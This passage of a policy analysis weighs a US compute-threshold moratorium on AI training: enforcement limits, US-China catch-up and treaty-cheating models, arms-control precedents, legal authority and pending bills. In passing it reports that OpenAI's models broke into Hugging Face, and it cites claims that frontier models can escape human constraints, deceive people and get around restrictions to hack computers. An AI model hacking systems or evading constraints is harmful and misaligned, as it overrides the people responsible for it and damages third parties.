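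Most of this advantage disappears between 10^26 and 10^25. At 10^25, a site that could finish a run in 100 days is too small for satellites to find reliably, and random inspections would take more visits than the workplace-safety agency makes. Supervising the thirteen known developers would still be manageable, but finding an unknown one would depend much more on chip registers and informants. At 10^24, inspectors would have little to rely on besides those registers and informants. If better training methods forced Congress to lower the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 after a year or two, the rule would become much harder to enforce just as more developers became able to break it.

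## Whether the United States and China would hold back together

Every company known to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP is American, so an American ban at that level would not stop any Chinese developer. This leads to the usual objection to a moratorium, that a country that stops alone gives up its lead and no government will stop if it expects that to happen. The strength of the objection depends on how long the lead would last and whether China would stop too.

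### How long the American lead would last

Scher and colleagues expect an American pause to gain around six months, and the AI Futures Project expects about a year. The AI Futures Project's estimate is longer, even though it puts the present American lead at only four to eight months, because a pause would leave Chinese companies less American work to copy.

The economist Li Gan builds this idea into a model of a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning methods and model outputs that reach it from the leader. In a simplified version, suppose both advance one unit a month and the follower is six months behind, so the gap is six units. If the follower gains 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, the monthly gain from diffusion equals about 13% of the gap.

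If the leader halts, the follower copies less every month because less remains to copy. After six months it has closed about four of the six units, but its speed has fallen by more than half, and the last two take another six months. If a is the follower's own progress per month, δ the share of the gap that copying closes per month and G the gap, the catch-up time is:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ = ln(1 + 0.8/0.2) ÷ 0.133 ≈ 12 months

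Without copying, the follower would need the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate. If half its progress came from copying, it would need a little over eight months. The two estimates therefore differ mainly on how much Chinese progress depends on American work, which nobody has measured.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) takes both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and works out what would make them consistent, so it does not independently support the 12-month figure. For both to hold in the full model, copying has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. By the simpler formula, the share would be 94% if the lead were only four months and 58% if it were eight. If the lead is closer to four months, the 12-month figure looks optimistic.

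The AI Futures Project gives two further reasons why stopping alone might set the United States back less than it seems. First, American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so China may soon steal the results of a company that races ahead. A pause spent improving security could even leave the United States with a longer lead later. Second, American companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them, which makes a pause less risky but probably also short.

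### What a pause by one country would achieve

Gan extends the model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to include the follower. The 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed now applies to the leading country alone, and the follower adds a risk of its own.

| What happens | Chance of a catastrophe in either country |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
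| The leader pauses for 12 months and serves only customers | 71% |
| The leader spends 5% of its compute on capabilities and 25% on safety | 41% |
| The leader adopts a monthly risk limit | 97% |
| The leader keeps its newest models out of AI research | 87% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% |

The all-inference pause does poorly because the leader does no safety research during the year. The monthly risk limit and the rule against using new models in research both make the leader safer when Gan ignores the follower, but they raise the total risk when Gan includes the follower. Both rules slow the leader most when its models are very capable. The follower then catches up at the most dangerous stage, with less safety knowledge.

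These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them reaches the final stage, perhaps because it can then defend itself against the other's AI. Gan offers no evidence for this. If the second country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94% risk, the compute shares leave 86%, and a 24-month pause by both leaves 79%. The compute shares would then do better than the leader's pause. The model is therefore more useful for showing how a domestic rule can backfire than for choosing between rules.

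### Why an agreement would weaken over time

A joint pause would spare each country the fear of falling behind, but only if neither could gain by cheating. Gan considers an agreement under which both countries stop making their models more capable and continue safety research. Each could secretly resume capability research. The model gives the outcomes illustrative values, the same for both countries:

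| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country caught cheating in time gets only 1.0, because the other country restarts and the race resumes. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth no more than compliance when:

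1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 2.5, so p ≈ 0.32

Monitoring has to find the secret project before the cheating follower catches up with the leader's frozen models. Gan calls the time available the response window. It lasts 12 months at the start of the pause, so about a 3.2% chance of finding the project each month would be enough.

Monitoring also costs money, and a country will not spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more than racing. At the price Gan assumes, that gain would pay for monitoring with about a 5.6% chance of discovery per month. Reaching the required 32% chance of discovery would then take a window of at least 6.9 months.

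The longer a pause lasts, the less time each country has to respond if the other starts a secret training project. Both countries continue to buy chips, so a project that starts later has more computing power and makes the same progress sooner. This can happen even if the gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Monthly chance of discovery needed | Worth the cost to both? |
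|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If both countries also had to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors checked it, compliance would be safer and cheating less tempting, so the agreement could last until month 25.5. Halving the price of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, and a country that started cheating then could not catch up before a planned 36-month pause ended. Doubling the price would make the agreement not worth starting. If the leader needed two months to restart its research after an alarm, the limit would fall to month 10.9.

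*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's own plan for an international agreement, includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these limits. Such a pause would need much cheaper monitoring or slower growth in computing power. Gan treats that growth as fixed, but the cap on chip production that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would make the window shrink more slowly, although both governments would have to accept that term too.

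### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan says the dates depend on the inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The follower in the main example is also very weak, with its own research equal to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. The table below shows what happens as the follower does more of its own research and copies less. The percentages in the first column follow from Gan's assumption that research speeds up with the square root of compute.

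| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time at the start | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 7% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 18% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 50%, with no copying | 6.0 months | Never worthwhile |
| 100%, with no copying | 4.4 months | Never worthwhile |

China's position on this scale is uncertain. Chinese owners hold around 5% of the frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, and many Chinese chips are weaker than American ones, but Chinese companies also use rented and smuggled chips. If Chinese companies' own research matched what 7% of the leader's compute would produce, the agreement would last only eight months at the assumed cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, there would be enough time for an agreement to begin even if the follower had as much compute as the leader.

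The values of the outcomes are also guesses. They assume that governments see a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, half the figure in Gan's own simulation. With the simulation's risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join a race that would probably end in disaster, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. If the danger of full-speed development is 25% instead of 75%, the two countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost at once.

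Gan also assumes that a secret project succeeds once it passes the leader's frozen models, which may make cheating look more attractive than it is. In the main example, a leader that waited until the pause expired would still be first to build AI that outperforms top experts, in month 39.6. If only that achievement mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

The model also relies on a 32% chance of discovery, which is enough to remove the incentive to cheat but would miss a country that cheated anyway 68% of the time. A 95% chance of discovery within 12 months would require monitoring almost eight times as intense, which is more than four times the level either country would pay for in the example. Governments that fear a single secret breakthrough would probably want the higher figure. Gan leaves out false alarms, renegotiation and the military or commercial secrets that inspections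 could reveal.

Gan's agreement stops all capability research and therefore keeps the gap between the countries constant. A narrow rule, such as a joint limit of 10^26 FLOP, would shrink the American lead even if everyone obeyed, because American companies would have to stop at the limit while Chinese companies could keep scaling up until they reached it. This gives China more reason than the United States to accept a narrow rule. Such a rule may be among the hardest to sell in America as a joint agreement, even though it is the easiest to enforce there.

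### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have started to talk about AI, though not about limiting training. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises.

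The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The name does not mean the talks are about the vastly superhuman systems that MIRI wants to prevent. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says "AI" throughout. The two statements are otherwise almost identical, and neither mentions a limit on training.

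By mid-November, neither government had said which incidents would require an alert, who would run the channel, or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel might help if a dangerous model escaped, but a country could honestly report every accident and still train models of any size.

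Trump did not want the September summit to go further. On the day of the talks, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi because he thought it would harm American firms. But *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi used the summit to call for AI to develop under human control, so Trump's account of the Chinese position was at best incomplete.

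By November Trump's language had softened. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that tried to control and suppress the technology (both statements are in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The change makes further talks easier, but a ban on training runs is the kind of regulation Trump still rejects.

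The clearest result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that a human should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This restricts how armies use AI but doesn't limit how capable it becomes or require either country to give up chips or models. Bessent also thinks American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

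Before the summit, Bessent said in a speech that the governments expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be more useful for a future moratorium, because each side would learn how the other judges danger. The second stage of MIRI's route to a halt would go much further. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

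### What China and Britain want

Chinese officials have become more willing to discuss extreme risks in public. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is good evidence that the Party allows its officials to take such risks seriously, but it does not commit the government to anything.

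The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such a law could cover training and would give Chinese regulators experience inspecting developers. But companies that comply with standards can continue their work, and nothing in the announcement suggests a ban.

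Beijing's support for restraint may also be partly strategic, because the country behind in a race gains most from a rule that mainly stops the leader. A proposal that required Chinese companies to give something up, such as by opening their largest clusters to foreign inspectors, would be much stronger evidence of sincere support. Before the September summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) said each government saw the other as the problem.

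Britain has proposed a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that a tipping point might be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could let them accept inspections without appearing to give in to each other. However, Burnham has not proposed a compute limit, and Britain has little of its own to offer in return for a halt, since none of the thirteen developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP is a British company.

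### Chip controls as leverage

The United States is trying to slow Chinese AI while it talks to China. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, it announced tighter restrictions on advanced chips. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import.

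The rule could slow Moonshot's releases. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the company expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate at which it copies the leader would lengthen it to 14.9. Small cuts of equal percentage to either rate add about the same delay, so protecting American models and methods may matter as much as controlling hardware.

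Extra catch-up time would make it safer for the United States to pause alone and would give inspectors longer to discover a secret project. But chip controls could make China less willing to keep an agreement. In Gan's main example, each country gets an equal share of power after a race. If the leader could expect 55% instead, the follower would have less to gain from complying and more to gain from a successful breakout. The agreement would then last only until month 10.8. At 60%, it would fail before the end of the third month.

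Washington could instead offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, much as MIRI's draft would reserve chip sales for members. How much China would concede in return is unclear. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy with a licence, and AsiaOne reports that Bessent complained they have ordered few because China wants its own supply. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If so, the offer should remain valuable for some time, though less so with every improvement in Chinese chips. A separate Chinese supply chain would also make new chips harder to count, because governments now rely on production being concentrated in a few companies.

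### What nuclear treaties can teach

Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of their nuclear forces while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. START I, which they signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Its successor, New START, lowered the limit on deployed warheads to 1,550. The treaties limited large objects that satellites could often see. Both sides exchanged lists of their weapons, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and allowed short-notice inspections. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their design.

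Inspections were acceptable because they counted the weapons without revealing how they worked. An inspector who only counts AI chips likewise learns little about a company's methods. But the same chips can run a legal chatbot or train a forbidden model, so the inspector also has to find out what they are being used for, which may expose trade secrets or military work. Gan cites research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. Chips that could prove how much training they had done without revealing anything else would protect secrets as the cover on the missile did.

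Small violations also mattered less in nuclear arms control than they might under a training moratorium. An American government assessment of START covered what monitors could observe, whether cheating would matter strategically, and whether the United States could respond in time. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads, so inspections did not have to find every one. A single hidden training run, however, might produce a model that gives one country a decisive advantage. New chips and better methods also make a secret AI project cheaper over time, whereas nuclear weapons did not become several times cheaper to build each year.

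Barnett adds that a country would have to show its rivals that it has no large stock of unregistered chips, even at secret military sites. START had a similar problem with undeclared missiles, but chips are far smaller. If nobody trusted the monitoring, governments could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. The AI Futures Project thinks an international pause without advance preparation might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips. A shutdown would be simple to check, but people would lose many of the services that a training ban isn't supposed to affect.

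The later history of New START is discouraging. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A missile limit can last a few years without inspections because new missiles take years to build and deploy. In Gan's example, two years into a pause, a secret AI project could catch up within six months, so a similar gap in inspections could end a pause agreement.

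### What the ozone treaty can teach

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more successful precedent. It first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and later versions phased them out. Every country eventually joined. Checking compliance was not very intrusive and did not require anyone to open a military site. Governments mostly reported their own production and trade, and the small number of manufacturers made these reports easier to compile.

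Scientists could also measure the chemicals in the atmosphere, which didn't require permission to inspect the countries emitting them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A training run releases nothing that other countries could measure in this way.

The economics were easier too. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A country that stopped using CFCs early lost some money but no military advantage. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile to join and to comply. An AI agreement could similarly restrict sales of chips and cloud services to countries that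 stayed out. Substitutes would be harder to provide. Specialised systems for medicine or science could replace some uses of more powerful general models, but not the strategic advantage that each government fears the other will gain.

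## Whether the United States government has the legal power and the votes

A deal with China would still require American law, because an agreement between two governments does not by itself stop an American company from using its own chips. A president could try to impose a ban by executive order, which would be quicker than passing a statute but would probably fail in court. A statute passed by Congress would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge, but its supporters are far short of the votes they need.

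### What a president could do without Congress

President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order used the Act's power to collect information from companies. Officials had mostly used that power to survey defence suppliers.

The government's power to ask about a training run does not allow it to forbid the run. Another part of the Defense Production Act lets the president put defence contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities to defence needs. A government lawyer could argue that this covers AI chips. The all-inference pause would suit that argument better than a plain training ban, because it assigns the chips to a use, running existing models. But Congress wrote this power to get goods produced, and the president may control the general distribution of a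 material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence. A wilful violation carries at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, a trivial sum compared with the price of a $35 billion cluster.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act carries much heavier penalties, including prison terms of up to 20 years. A president can use it after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it covers property in which a foreigner has any interest. OpenAI's investors include the Japanese company SoftBank, so a determined lawyer might argue that the Act covers OpenAI's chips. The foreign threat would be harder to establish, since most supporters of a moratorium fear what American models may do on their own. Courts have also read the Act narrowly. In 2020 judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use it against the video app TikTok,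 partly because the Act exempts informational materials. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

Export-control law governs what leaves the country, so it could not replace a domestic ban on training, though it could support one by making it harder to move a forbidden run overseas. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Trump administration dropped it that May. The rule would have restricted sending a finished model abroad, but a company could still have trained the model in the United States.

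Presidents who claim sweeping powers under old, general laws have often lost in the Supreme Court. In 1952 the Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Several justices noted that Congress had considered giving presidents this power and decided against it. A president who ordered a training ban after Congress had voted one down would be in a similar position. In 2022 the Court said that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Halting the largest projects of an industry that invests nearly $1 trillion a year would surely be such a decision.

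Trump takes a broader view of existing law, writing in September 2026 that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Prosecutors can charge a company with hacking or fraud, but those crimes don't depend on the size of a training run. Compute might matter more in civil lawsuits. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, suggests that courts could treat a model's training compute as evidence that its developer should have foreseen a harm. That would make very large models riskier to build without making them illegal.

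### The challenge in court

Villasenor, writing for Brookings, predicted that a moratorium would face an immediate legal challenge even if Congress passed it. He noted that Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce has limits, and he saw a good but untested argument that the First Amendment, which protects speech and the right to receive information, lets a company train a model on any data it obtained lawfully. Nuala O'Connor, a former senior lawyer at Walmart who works on technology governance, was still unsure in December 2026 whether any legal mechanism existed for an industry-wide pause. She thought product liability and tighter export controls were more likely, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

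Villasenor is almost certainly right that companies would sue, but the precedents mostly favour Congress. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could ban growing marijuana at home for personal use because of the effect on the national market. Congress has a much stronger legal case for regulating a $1.5 billion training run that uses chips from Taiwan to make a product for customers in every state.

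The speech argument is more serious. In 2011 the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records, treating the creation and sharing of information as speech. But a law may burden speech if it serves an important purpose unrelated to the speech's content and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Court used this kind of test when it unanimously upheld a law that made TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose the American market, although about 170 million Americans used it. A compute limit should do fairly well under the same test, because it restricts the number of operations regardless of a model's training data or output, and it leaves every existing model in use. A ban on models that can deceive people depends more on the content of their output. MIRI's proposed ban on publishing certain research would restrict speech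 directly, which American courts rarely allow.

Companies would also claim that the government had taken their property without compensation. In 2002, however, the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The landowners could build nothing during that time, whereas the owner of an AI cluster could still earn money from inference.

If a judge suspended a six-month moratorium while the courts considered it, the moratorium could expire before it had stopped a single training run. The Supreme Court decided the challenge to the TikTok law almost nine months after President Biden signed it in April 2024, even though Congress had sent all challenges straight to a federal appeals court. Congress could keep a moratorium from expiring this way by not counting any period of suspension towards the six months.

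### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the bill that comes closest to a compute-threshold moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September 2026. It combines a pause based on compute with a permanent ban based on capability.

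According to the sponsors' summary, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A licensing system would then replace the moratorium, and companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

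This rule is somewhat broader than a ban at 10^26 and would be much harder to enforce against a hidden developer. The length of the pause is difficult to predict because the president would nominate the department's leaders and the Senate would have to confirm them. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules, while one who liked it could take years to fill them.

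Stan reports that the permanent ban covers systems that outperform people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, seem to have narrowed the first definition while drafting. Their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If the model did qualify, the original definition might have banned a product that had just gone on sale.

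A further clause could still outlaw today's models. It bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive people, to change its own functions and to help design weapons of mass destruction. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The libertarian magazine opposes the bill, but it has a good point about this clause. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate AI research, so by their account the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use.

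This makes the Act much broader than a compute threshold alone would. A ban on possession could force companies to withdraw models that people already use. It could also cover a small open model on someone's own computer, since the list of traits sets no minimum model size. The wording is also legally risky because a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. A developer can calculate whether a run will pass 10^25 operations but can only guess whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence.

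The penalties make this uncertainty more serious. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Twenty years is also the maximum under the emergency-powers and export-control laws, so the term has precedent. But Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. An engineer who ignored a serious chance that a run would exceed the limit could therefore be guilty without intending to exceed it. These penalties would deter a company far more than New York's $3 million fines, but juries and prosecutors might hesitate to use them against someone who miscounted.

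Even some people who want strong regulation have not supported the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, favours a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did endorse the bill, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

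### Other proposals to stop or slow AI

Casar has suggested a smaller bill for the next Congress. In early November he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a few days later he told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject might win some Republican support. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which, Reason notes, uses the term once and never defines it. A definition would be hard to write. Anthropic says its models already write most of its code, so banning AI from contributing to AI research would stop current work, while banning AI from doing all of the research might come too late. Inspectors would also have to find out what models were doing inside the companies, as they would under the nine-month rule. Despite its narrow purpose, the bill would be harder to enforce than a limit on compute.

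Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, called in December for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She also wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Slotkin is not from the party's progressive wing, and Michigan voted for Trump in 2024, so her support suggests that a pause has some appeal among more centrist Democrats. She presents the pause as a matter of national security. But her proposal is very broad, and each part would add opponents. Chip makers and builders could accept a training ban much more easily than a halt to new data centres.

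Sanders had already introduced S. 4214, a bill whose text is dated 25 March and which would stop data-centre construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, is the House sponsor. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), she blames AI for surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. These harms are more familiar than superintelligence, so such a bill might attract voters who have never thought about training compute. But it would not limit training on existing clusters.

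Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Development could continue until an official gave such an order, so the bill would not impose a moratorium. But it would give the executive branch a clear power that it now lacks, allowing a future president to act against a dangerous system without waiting for Congress. The company would probably dispute in court whether the system was dangerous enough.

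The AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would apply to the same few companies as a narrow training ban. It would define advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined them in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). The Energy Department would test advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control, and companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, less than 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing power in 2026. Blackburn has put the same testing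 programme into her own bill, which would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system until they had complied, according to an outline from her office.

Other bipartisan bills would require less. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

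| Proposal | Main sponsors | Effect on a large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Forbidden from 10^25 operations until a new department sets rules |
| Slotkin's proposed pause | Slotkin (Democrat) | Forbidden for the most advanced models |
| Casar's proposed ban on self-improving AI | Casar (Democrat) | Depends on how much AI contributes to the research |
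| Data-centre moratorium | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Allowed on existing hardware |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Allowed unless an official orders a halt |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blackburn (Republicans), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Allowed, with federal testing above 10^26 operations |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Allowed if the developer publishes a safety framework |
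| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Allowed |

All bills now before Congress will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and look for new supporters.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the companies' appeals

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which gave supporters of these bills a vivid example to cite. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act about two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Bills usually take longer than that to write, so the attack probably helped the bill's reception more than it shaped the text. Sanders and Casar could say in September that today's models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", and they made this ability one of the forbidden precursor traits.

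MIRI hopes that a frightening accident could change political opinion quickly, and the attack offers some evidence on whether it would. Within ten weeks, members of Congress had proposed both a kill switch and a ban on superintelligence. But Roll Call reported in mid-September that neither party had united behind a plan and that no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, called the industry's warnings overstated and said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. The attack did not produce a law, though an accident that killed people might have a greater effect.

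The public appeals by Amodei, Altman and Musk that month also had mixed results. They made the danger harder to dismiss as the invention of outsiders, and Sanders used the companies' admissions as his main argument. But Johnson concluded that companies that want to slow down can do so without the government. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then make binding.

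The companies' leaders are not asking for a domestic moratorium either. Newsweek reports that Amodei said in December he would be open to a verifiable pause on advanced AI if it were "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely. In the meantime, he prefers limits on the pace of AI development at home and tighter chip controls to slow China. Casar says that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. A legislator who voted for a domestic moratorium could therefore cite Amodei's warnings about the danger but could not claim his support for the policy.

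### What voters want

A recent Quinnipiac University survey, reported by Newsweek, found that 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Newsweek does not give the exact questions, the sample size or the dates.

A poll on guardrails, even a perfect one, would be weak evidence of support for a moratorium, because the term covers both the voluntary guidelines in the Stop Rogue AI Act and a 20-year prison sentence. Even Trump has spoken in favour of minimum guardrails. A legislator could therefore satisfy nearly all of the 91% without restricting any training runs.

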